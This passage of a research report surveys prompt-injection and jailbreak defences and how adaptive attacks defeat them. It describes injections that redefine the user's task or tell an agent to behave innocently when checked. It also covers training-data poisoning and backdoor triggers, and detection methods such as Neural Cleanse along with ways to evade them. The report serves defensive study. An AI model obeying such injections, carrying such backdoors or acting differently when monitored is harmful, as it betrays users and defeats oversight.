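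Nasr and colleagues checked all of their attacks by hand to rule out such errors. Attacks on agents are easier to judge, because a program can check whether the agent sent the email or deleted the file. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, uses such checks on an agent working with simulated email, chat and travel accounts. Even there, the automatic check sometimes went wrong during a competition run by Nasr's team, and people had to rule on appeals.

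### Why there is no ε for jailbreaks

For a classifier, ε limits the attacker to input changes small enough that the correct label stays the same. The tester can then count any wrong label as a successful attack without further judgment.

A jailbreaker can send any text. It can be long, in another language or spread over twenty messages, and it doesn't have to resemble an original prompt. A tester could impose a limit, for instance by letting the attacker add only 20 tokens to a fixed request, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that still allows about 10⁹⁴ strings, far too many to check. Real attackers would also ignore the limit, so a model that resists every 20-token string might still be jailbroken over many messages.

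Success is also hard to define. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando et al., 2025) points out that aims such as making a model produce "harmful" responses are difficult to state formally. A general explanation of how nerve agents affect the body is in textbooks, while a list of suppliers might look harmless but be dangerous. Two careful judges could disagree about many replies between these two examples, and would then calculate different attack success rates.

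It is also harder to measure how much a defence reduces a language model's performance. For an image classifier, the developer can check how much accuracy was lost on unaltered images, but according to Rando and colleagues, the developer of a language model has to determine whether it has kept its general abilities, which no single test covers. They conclude that the new problems are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the old ones, so progress is increasingly hard to track. They add that researchers haven't solved even the version with a clearly defined ε, which they call a toy problem.

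A successful jailbreak is evidence of a vulnerability, and a developer can compare two language models under the same attack. But the developer can't plot accuracy against the perturbation size ε, as they could for a classifier, or prove that the model is safe within a given radius.

### The Attacker Moves Second

The defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked work in four different ways:

- **Changing the prompt.** Spotlighting marks untrusted text and tells the model not to obey any instructions inside it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds a prompt that its designers optimised to prevent jailbreaks.
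- **Training on attacks.** Circuit Breakers trains a model to resist jailbreaks. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train it to ignore injected instructions.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate detectors that try to recognise malicious text.
- **Keeping a secret from the attacker.** Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under examination. If it fails to, the text probably contains instructions that distracted it. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the action probably came from something it read.

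The team tested seven of these on AgentDojo, all with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack in this table is a single injection template that comes with the benchmark. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent still completed.

| Defence | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
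| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |

PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. Many successful injections looked like routine office notes, such as a company policy requiring an extra step whenever somebody reschedules a meeting. A filter that blocked all such notes would also block many real ones.

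The other five defences did no better. Reinforcement learning broke RPO in 98% of cases and Circuit Breakers in all of them. It also made a model trained with StruQ print the attacker's phrase in every case the team tried. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search succeeded 96% of the time. Data Sentinel's designers had reported that it missed almost no injections, even under some attacks adapted to it. The new attack evaded Data Sentinel every time by redefining the user's task instead of openly replacing it. The model then did the attacker's task about as accurately as it would have without a defence.

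As with thermometer encoding, the models trained on weak attacks had learned to resist those attacks but not stronger ones. On another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded against the MELON defence 76% of the time when the attacker had no details of how MELON worked. Once the attacker had those details, it wrote injections that told the agent to behave innocently if it was only summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

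Against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, a successful search needed a median of 13 queries. With a defence, the median was between 14 and 46. The team assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and deliberately did not study how hard each defence was to break. That omission would matter more if any defence had come close to making attacks take a thousand times more computing power, because such a defence would be worth having even if it eventually failed.

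The choice of underlying model affected the success rate more than some of the defences did. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence and in 47% to 81% with one, below the headline figure of over 90%. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would have raised these rates, but they didn't test this. The fixed attack had a success rate of 0% against the same undefended model, so a developer who ran only that attack would have concluded that GPT-5 Mini was immune.

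The team also left out a promising type of defence, the plan-then-execute system. The agent in such a system decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted text, so an injection can't add new ones. Most of the attacks the team chose would have been certain to fail against it. However, such an agent can do fewer kinds of work, because many tasks depend on what an email or web page contains. The results are therefore strong evidence against defences based on prompts, filters and training on fixed attacks, but only weak evidence about restricting what an agent can do.

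Automated attacks also miss vulnerabilities that people find. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. Anthropic similarly finds that human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at discovering creative attacks.

### Continuous testing of agents

Google DeepMind was already testing Gemini with adaptive attacks before that paper came out. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes a set of attacks that the company runs continuously against past, current and upcoming versions of the model. In the main scenario, Gemini manages a user's email, and its conversation history contains private details such as a passport number. The attacker can only send the user an email, and tries to word it so that Gemini forwards the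 details. An attack succeeds if Gemini calls the email tool with the right information, which is easy to check.

Several attacks search for wording that works. In some, another language model repeatedly rewrites the email, guided either by a score for how close Gemini came to making the call or only by Gemini's visible response. Another attack adds random tokens to the email and keeps those that make the call more likely. The team also adapted the attacks to each defence it considered, and defences that had seemed effective against the original attacks did much worse against the adapted ones. The team then trained Gemini 2.5 on injections the attacks had produced, which made the model more resistant but not immune.

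Running the attacks on every version is useful because a more capable model isn't necessarily safer. A model that has become better at following instructions may also be better at following an attacker's, and a developer who tested only the previous version wouldn't notice.

OpenAI has built its own attacker, GPT-Red. The company trained it by self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. GPT-Red also helps train the models it attacks. This is closer to the adversarial training that worked for classifiers than training on a fixed list of attacks would be, because GPT-Red can keep looking for new weaknesses as the model improves. The risk is that the model learns to resist GPT-Red but not other attackers.

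### Current figures for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the classifiers and other safeguards in the finished product. One test uses a fixed set of prompts that GPT-Red and other attacker models wrote to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that this puts the older models at a disadvantage. Half of the prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI did not use for training, which helps show whether the model also resists unfamiliar attacks.

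A second jailbreak test uses attackers that adjust their strategy over several messages. The model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe assistance in all n attempts, and OpenAI reports the result for different values of n. Astra did better than earlier models on this test, against attackers quite different from those in its training. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra had a refusal rate of 91.5% on the company's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

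OpenAI reports that Astra was less vulnerable to prompt injection than Sol in two tests, but the size of the improvement differed greatly. When GPT-Red hid instructions in material that the agent read, the average success rate per attempt fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra, an 18-fold reduction. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a threefold reduction. The Gray Swan test used 1,810 selected attacks on coding, tool-use and computer-use agents, and the version of Astra tested had safeguards enabled.

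The different numbers of attempts probably don't explain much of this gap. If attempts were independent, the Gray Swan figures would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, which is still only a 3.5-fold reduction. More likely, Astra learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack better than other styles, though the Gray Swan attacks may simply be harder.

### Current figures for Claude

Claude Opus 5.5 roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on the prompt injection tests that Anthropic reports, so the July figures for Opus 5 are a rough upper limit for the newer model on the same tests. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic found no critical-severity jailbreak, but this result describes the worst case found and can't be converted into a success rate.

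On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% with 15, according to the passage of Anthropic's card quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). With 15 attempts, they succeeded in 5.5% of cases against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company. In a separate test of browser agents with safeguards on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

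Success rates for prompt injection vary with the safeguards, the environment and the number of attempts, so a single figure would hide most of the variation. In a browser test, 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat. VentureBeat also reports that safeguards helped less when the older Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and within 200 attempts the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

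### Which figures can be compared

OpenAI's 0.21% and Anthropic's 0% for browser agents can't be compared because the attackers, tasks and safeguards all differ. Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreak requests. The remaining 8.5% happens to equal its Gray Swan result, but the jailbreak test involves users asking for forbidden help, while the Gray Swan test involves third parties giving instructions to an agent.

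Gray Swan's benchmark is the closest to a common test, but even its results aren't comparable across system cards. Anthropic's July card reports an attack success rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI's September card reports 27.0% for the same model and number of attempts. The sets of attacks or the model's settings may have differed. Gray Swan also runs public injection competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government AI institutes in the UK and US, report on a large one.

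Opus 5's 2.0% therefore shouldn't be compared directly with Astra's 8.5%. Comparing each model with Sol in the same card is safer. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's and Astra's was about a third, which suggests that Opus 5 is more resistant than Astra. This assumes that the ratios would stay about the same with a different set of attacks, which nobody can check from the published figures.

Both results also come from attacks that Gray Swan had selected in advance. An attacker who could study either model and adapt would probably do better, as the search did against GPT-5 Mini, but the benchmark can't measure how much better.

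## Checking training data for poisoning

An automated attacker is unlikely to find a backdoor by trying prompts, because it would have to guess a deliberately obscure trigger. Developers therefore also search the training data for planted material, though there may be very little of it. In October 2025, researchers showed that 250 documents were enough to put a simple backdoor into language models of four sizes. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

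### How planted examples change a model

Training adjusts a model's weights to fit its examples, whether they are genuine or planted. The simplest attack is label flipping. Suppose a spam filter is trained on 100 emails that contain the word "refund", 90 of them labelled "spam". The filter learns that the word is a sign of spam. If an attacker changes 60 of those labels to "legitimate", only 30 of the 100 emails are still labelled "spam", so the filter learns the opposite and lets refund scams through. A developer who tests the filter on correctly labelled emails will probably notice. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this kind of attack with backdoors, which leave accuracy on clean inputs intact.

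To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds training data that teaches the model to produce a particular output after a trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) built each poisoned document from up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. Because a language model learns to predict the next token, it learns to produce gibberish after the trigger. Ordinary text almost never contains this trigger, so the clean data does little to weaken the association, and the model writes normally when the trigger is absent.

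### Who could plant them

Pretraining data is the easiest for an attacker to reach because most of it comes from the public web. An attacker can buy expired domains or edit Wikipedia. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a large open dataset. An attacker can also post comments on other people's websites, which Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues study in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026).

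Companies usually collect fine-tuning data privately, so the attacker has to work as a contractor, contribute to a crowdsourced collection or publish a dataset that the developer chooses to download. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a version of the last method, in which the attacker offers training data that improves a model's score on a benchmark. Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, so a few bad examples have a larger effect. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) cites an attack in which poisoning 0.1% of the training data raised the share of negative responses from 0% to 40%.

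Human feedback usually comes from people judging which of two answers is better. A reward model learns to predict these judgments, and the language model then trains to score well on it. A rater could consistently prefer harmful answers whenever a trigger appears. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes how the reward model would then learn the backdoor and pass it on to the language model. Raters and their managers are best placed to do this, but ordinary users could too if the company trains on their ratings.

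### The 250-document study

Souly and colleagues, who include staff from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller models and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

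To measure the effect, the researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary texts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so gibberish scores high. An increase of more than 50 means the text has visibly degraded. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size when the training data contained 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100.

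The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. If the percentage had determined success, the attack should have been much weaker on the largest model. When the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the number of clean ones, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The team suspects that a model needs a certain number of separate training updates on poisoned examples to learn the behaviour.

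The study did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic post-training. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened another of the team's backdoors, which made a model switch from English to German. The study also did not cover models above 13 billion parameters or test more dangerous behaviours, such as writing insecure code, in pretraining. The team did not try to get the poisoned documents into a company's real dataset. Anthropic considers that step the attacker's main difficulty, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make the page longer.

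### Where 250 documents are not enough

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more damaging backdoor, which makes a command-line agent download and run an attacker's program. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then gave the models clean post-training. In a model with 4 billion parameters and 0.1% of the data poisoned (roughly 500,000 documents), the backdoor worked at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing the word "anthropic". The rate on a single try was 50.9%. When the trigger was an obscure string of characters, the rates were 10.5% in 32 tries and 1.8% on a single try.

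With 250 documents, the backdoor failed in all five runs, which covered both triggers. The table shows the results for the obscure trigger after all training, again within 32 tries.

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

The table shows no clear pattern above 250 documents, and each figure comes from a single run. Results varied a lot when the team repeated runs, so the table can't establish a threshold. It does suggest that 250 documents are too few to teach a model a harder behaviour that also has to survive post-training.

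For some kinds of poison, the percentage of training data that is poisoned matters. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, gave models a hidden fondness for a person, country or religion, and found that 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000, both 40%. Clean examples may dilute a general preference because no rare trigger distinguishes it. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, also found that the overall loss of quality on clean text grows with the poisoned share. The evidence that attacks need a near-constant number of poisoned examples is therefore strongest for simple behaviours tied to a trigger.

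### Provenance records and hashes

A provenance record lists where each document came from, when the developer downloaded it and how it was processed. A developer can use these records to give less weight to sources that anyone can edit, and to remove everything from a source that later turns out to be compromised. Neither records nor hashes help much against a malicious comment on a reputable website, because the page is genuine and the comment may have been posted before the hash was computed.

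Graf and colleagues estimated how often such a comment would reach the training data. Of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, 3.4% had comments. When they replaced real comments with planted text, 71.9% of it survived the conversion of web pages to plain text, and 5.5% of that survived the filters used for an open language model. Multiplying these three rates gives about 0.13%. An attacker who wanted 250 documents in the final dataset would have to post on roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated tools.

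This may be an overestimate, because the team tested only one set of filters and did not post on live websites, where spam protection might have stopped them. Comments also had a limited effect on the finished model. In the team's largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the data raised the preference for one company over its rival by 19.0 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning on clean data.

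Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. A developer could also compare copies of a page from different dates and treat newly added comments as higher risk. All of these methods require better records than a list of web addresses.

### Filtering and deduplication

Deduplication removes repeated documents, so it catches an attacker who posts the same text many times. It had no effect on the planted comments, and attackers can easily avoid it. Hu and colleagues had a language model write their poisoned documents on thousands of topics and in 50 styles, such as forum answers and changelogs. Many of the documents stated as fact that the trigger leads to the command. This worked far better than planting sample conversations (92.7% against 3.2% for the file-path trigger), and such prose is harder to filter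 out.

Other filters look for text that seems odd. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* tested one that flags examples with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model predicts poorly. When set to wrongly flag 5% of clean examples, it caught 2.8% of the poison in one dataset and none in two others, which is worse than flagging examples at random. It failed because the poisoned examples were more predictable than the clean ones. A second filter, which flags examples that the model fits badly after some training, ranked almost all the poisoned examples as less suspicious than the clean ones. A developer who knew this could reverse the filter, but it would then miss poison made of random gibberish.

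*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones, then tried to find the poisoned ones using several anomaly detectors and a language-model judge. Most configurations found none of them.

*Phantom Transfer* gave the defender even more help. Draganov and colleagues told one model to love, say, the United Kingdom while giving short answers to ordinary questions, then deleted every answer that mentioned or visibly favoured it. Other models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour the United Kingdom. The attack still worked when a filtering model had a full description of it, and when another model paraphrased every answer. None of the 11 defences the team tried on the data reliably stopped it. But their datasets were entirely poisoned by default, so the attacker had far more control than someone who contributes a few hundred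 examples.

Paraphrasing training data helps against cruder poisoning. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite web text, the rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims.

The attack needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, which is a further problem for filters designed around percentages. Some earlier research assumed that attackers control 0.1% of the training data. A developer who considered anything below that level safe would have allowed up to about 155,000 poisoned documents in the 13-billion-parameter model's dataset, more than 600 times as many as the attack needed. The same percentage allows even more as datasets grow.

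Suppose instead that the developer has a good filter that catches 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. In a dataset of 260 million documents with 250 poisoned ones, it would flag 225 poisoned documents and about 260,000 clean ones, too many for people to review. The developer could delete everything flagged and lose only about 0.1% of the clean documents, and the 25 remaining poisoned documents would probably be too few for the attack to work. But if the attacker plants 2,500 documents, 250 will get through. If the attacker plants 25,000, the filter would have to catch more than 99% of them to let fewer than 250 through. This is why Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need to catch nearly all poisoned documents.

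Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than jailbreaks, because a poisoner has to commit to the documents before the developer inspects them, and the developer can use methods the poisoner didn't anticipate. With jailbreaks, the attacker can study the finished defence.

### Outliers in the model's internal representations

Poison that looks normal to a person may look unusual inside a model trained on it. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use this to clean the training data of image classifiers:

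1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. Take the examples with one label and record the network's representation of each, which is the list of numbers that a late layer produces.
3. Calculate the average representation and subtract it from each one.
4. Find the top singular direction v, along which the results vary most.
5. Score each example by its squared projection onto that direction, ((R(x) − mean) · v)², where R(x) is its representation.
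6. Remove the 1.5 × k examples with the highest scores, where k is the largest number of poisoned examples the developer expects.
7. Do the same for every other label, then retrain from scratch.

For example, suppose a class has 190 clean images, half with the representation (0, 1) and half with (0, −1), and 10 poisoned images at (10, 0). The average is (0.5, 0). After the developer subtracts it from each representation, the variance is 4.75 along the first coordinate and 0.95 along the second, so v points along the first. Each poisoned image scores 9.5², or 90.25, and each clean one scores 0.25. With k = 10, the developer removes 15 images, which are the 10 poisoned ones and 5 clean ones.

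If the poisoned images were at (2, 0), the variance along the first coordinate would be only 0.19. The top direction would then be the second coordinate. The poisoned images score zero on it, so the developer would remove 15 clean images.

The method therefore assumes that the poison forms a small group whose average is far from that of the clean examples. Tran and colleagues prove that it works if the squared distance between the averages is at least 6σ²/s, where s is the poison's share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on the variance in any direction. For s = 5%, the condition requires a distance of about 11σ, which is stricter than necessary, since the example worked at 10σ. Rare poison is a problem because the required distance grows as s shrinks, reaching about 1,900σ at s = 0.00016%.

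The assumption often holds when the attacker mislabels images that carry a visible mark. The mark is the only reliable clue to the wrong label, so the network learns to amplify it. On CIFAR-10, 250 such images, or 5% of a class, made the network misclassify about 90% of marked test images, while its accuracy on ordinary images stayed normal. After the data was cleaned and the network retrained, its error rate on marked images was within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

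*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) used poisoned images that did not separate clearly from the rest of their class. The testers applied the spectral method directly to the class containing the 100 poisoned images and allowed it to flag 135 images. Even so, it found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes, and only about half in the best case.

Language models pose a further difficulty because pretraining text has no labels to group it by. Draganov and colleagues applied spectral signatures to the representations of whole question-and-answer pairs, but this did not stop their attack. The procedure also requires training twice, which would be extremely expensive for a large model, although a developer might try it on fine-tuning data.

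### Tracing an output back to its training examples

If a model produces a suspicious output, the developer can try to find the examples responsible. The direct way is to retrain without each example in turn and see what changes, but as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains, this usually takes too much computing power. Influence functions estimate the answer from the existing model. If f is the log-probability of the suspicious output and L(z) is the loss on training example z, then

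influence of z = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The term −H⁻¹∇L(z) estimates how the weights would move if z counted slightly more in training, and multiplying by ∇f estimates how this would change the output. A large positive score means that z made the output more likely. For a large model H is far too big to compute exactly, but *IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses an approximation that works with billions of parameters.

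A high score is a reason to read the document, but only weak evidence that the document caused the output. *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that an example may score highly because it shares some other feature with the output, such as topic. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several findings that the estimates can correspond only weakly to what happens when developers remove or reweight examples. Different methods can also give different results, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) raises the possibility that someone will choose the method that supports their preferred claim.

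It is also hard to measure how well attribution finds poison in practice, because nobody has a complete list of the bad examples in a real dataset. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) therefore plants known examples and checks whether attribution methods rank them highly. In a real investigation, the developer could remove a group of high-scoring documents, since removing just one of 250 similar documents would probably change little, and then retrain a small model to see whether the behaviour disappears.

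Attribution also needs a suspicious output to start from. A backdoored model may produce none until somebody uses the trigger, so the developer may first have to search the trained model for the backdoor.

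## Searching a trained model for backdoors

A company that builds a product on a downloaded model usually can't see the training data, so it has to look for backdoors in the model itself. Scanners can do this, but only for the kinds of trigger they are designed to detect. Microsoft released one in February 2026 that flagged 36 of 41 language models with planted backdoors and none of 13 clean ones. When other researchers ran it on 18 models poisoned without a trigger phrase, it flagged none.

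### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

In a simple example, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) fine-tunes a small language model to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even if the user suggests a wrong answer. Some training examples put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and teach the model to agree with the user. The resulting model accepts nearly every wrong suggestion that follows the phrase. Without the phrase, it answers about 88% of questions correctly, as it would without the backdoor.

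An accuracy test would show only the 88%, because nobody writes test questions that begin with "Quartz ledger:".

Image classifiers can also contain backdoors. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, trained a digit classifier to give one particular answer whenever a small white square appeared in the corner of the image. The square produced that answer 99.90% of the time. On images without the square, the classifier was 98.54% accurate, compared with 98.88% for a clean version. A company that had only the backdoored version couldn't make that comparison and would probably find 98.54% accuracy acceptable.

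### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion starts from a wrong answer and searches for an input pattern that produces it. Neural Cleanse does this for image classifiers. Getting a clean model to classify images of every other class as stop signs should take a large change, because the change has to override whatever the images show. If the model has a backdoor for stop signs, one small patch is enough for all of them. For each class, the tester therefore finds the smallest patch that makes the model assign every image to that class, then checks whether any class needs an unusually small one.

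This requires the weights and some correctly labelled images, but no knowledge of the trigger. For each class t, the tester does the following:

1. Create a mask m, which holds a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel, and a pattern Δ, which holds a colour for each pixel.
2. Apply them to clean images: x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the image, and where it is 0, the image stays the same.
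3. Use gradient descent to find the m and Δ that minimise L(f(x′), t) + λ‖m‖₁ over the clean images. The loss L falls as the model f becomes more likely to answer t. The second term is the sum of the mask's values, so it penalises large patches.
4. Adjust the weight λ during the search so that the patch stays small but still sends more than 99% of the images to class t.
5. Record the size of the mask, ‖m‖₁.

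Suppose the masks for a model's ten classes have sizes of 20, 90, 95, 98, 100, 102, 105, 108, 110 and 112. The median is 101. The distances from it are 81, 11, 6, 3, 1, 1, 4, 7, 9 and 11, and the median of those distances is 6.5. The tester multiplies 6.5 by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes are normally distributed, and gets about 9.6. The first class scores 81 / 9.6, or about 8.4. This is above the threshold of 2, so the tester flags that class as the likely target of a backdoor. The classes with mask sizes of 90 and 112 both score only 1.1, and a large mask wouldn't count as suspicious even with a high score.

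Medians are useful here because an outlier barely affects them. The ordinary standard deviation of the ten sizes is about 25.5, mostly because of the first class, so by that measure the class is only 2.9 standard deviations below the mean.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models for recognising digits, traffic signs and faces. All six scored above 3, and their clean counterparts scored below 2. The method was less precise at identifying which classes the attacker had targeted. In a model that recognises 1,283 people, it flagged the right person and 23 others. The full search on that model took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, or 1.3 hours when the team stopped early on unpromising classes.

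The recovered patch is not always the attacker's. For the digit classifier, it was in the same corner as the white square and slightly smaller. But in two face-recognition models, it was in a different part of the image and 6 to 11 times smaller than the original trigger. It still worked, so the tester could show that the model had a shortcut without learning what the attacker planned to use. Retraining the face-recognition models on correctly labelled images that carried the recovered patch was enough to repair them, reducing the original trigger's success rate from over 97% to at most 6.7%.

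### Triggers that defeat Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, that it works on images of every class, and that only a few classes are backdoor targets. An attacker who knows this can break any of these assumptions.

The simplest way to evade the outlier test is to use a bigger trigger. On traffic-sign images of 32 × 32 pixels, the test failed once the white square grew beyond 14 × 14, or about 19% of the image. An attacker can also plant many backdoors so that small masks no longer stand out, which worked when more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes had one. Wang and colleagues still recovered the right triggers, so a person looking at the patches might have noticed the backdoors that the test missed.

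Some triggers work only on images of one class. For example, a sticker might make the model read stop signs as speed limits but have no effect on other signs. To find these triggers, the tester has to search every pair of classes, which for the traffic signs means 1,806 searches instead of 43. Other triggers have no small patch to find. An attacker can use a sepia filter, which changes the colour of the whole image, or something that occurs naturally in pictures, such as a red car.

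*Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse could find a patch with a high success rate for any class, including those without a backdoor. The patch it found for "airplane" looked like an airplane. The search can also get stuck and miss the simple patches it was designed to find. As with PGD, a failed search is only weak evidence that there is nothing to find.

### Detectors trained on other models

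Another approach is to train a classifier to detect backdoored models. The tester trains many models, some clean and some backdoored, and summarises each one as a list of features, such as statistics of its weights. The classifier learns to tell the two groups apart, and the tester applies it to the suspect model. If the features come from the weights alone, the check is fast because the tester never has to run the suspect model. But the classifier may fail if the suspect model has a different design, or a different kind of backdoor, from the models used to train the classifier.

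The largest test of backdoor detectors was TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020 under IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. Contracted research teams wrote the detectors, and NIST ran the tests. The testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models' tasks included recognising traffic signs, classifying the sentiment of text, detecting malware and playing simple games. The largest model had 9 billion parameters.

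In each round, NIST published some models for training and kept others secret. Teams uploaded their detectors, which ran on the secret models without internet access, and could resubmit roughly every 12 hours. Because a team could use repeated submissions to tune its detector to the secret models, NIST held back a third set to check for overfitting. Later rounds provided fewer training models, sometimes just one clean and one backdoored, since a real buyer would rarely have hundreds of labelled examples.

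TrojAI first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so teams spent a lot of time adjusting their stated probabilities, and some capped their detectors' confidence. The programme later switched its main measure to the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

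According to Reese and colleagues, trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models. Analysing the weights was faster and worked best on small models with similar models available for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant. Neither approach transferred easily, and adapting an image detector to text took a lot of work. Results also varied by attack. Among existing detectors tested on models that recognise malicious Android apps, the best had an AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one way of choosing the trigger.

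False positives were a major problem throughout. A poorly trained model that keeps confusing two classes can look much like one with a backdoor. The testers tried to prevent this by making their models accurate and fairly resistant to adversarial examples, but teams still had to filter out many false alarms. A company scanning mediocre models from a public website would probably get more false alarms.

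Models can also develop "natural trojans", which are shortcuts that nobody planted. If nearly all the cows in the training images stand on grass, a classifier may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much as they would a planted trigger. Finding a natural trojan is useful for safety but doesn't show that the supplier was dishonest.

TrojAI provides less evidence about language models. One round had only 12 secret test models. If half of them had backdoors, ranking a single backdoored model below all the clean ones would lower a perfect AUC to 0.83. The text triggers were also mostly words or short phrases, which are easier to search for than topics or writing styles. Reese and colleagues nevertheless conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete, because there are too many possible inputs and the triggers can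 be too subtle.

Backdoors were much easier to find when the testers had fine-tuned a known clean model, because a detector could examine what had changed. A developer who downloads a modified version of a well-known model should therefore compare it with the original if a trustworthy copy exists.

### Sleeper Agents

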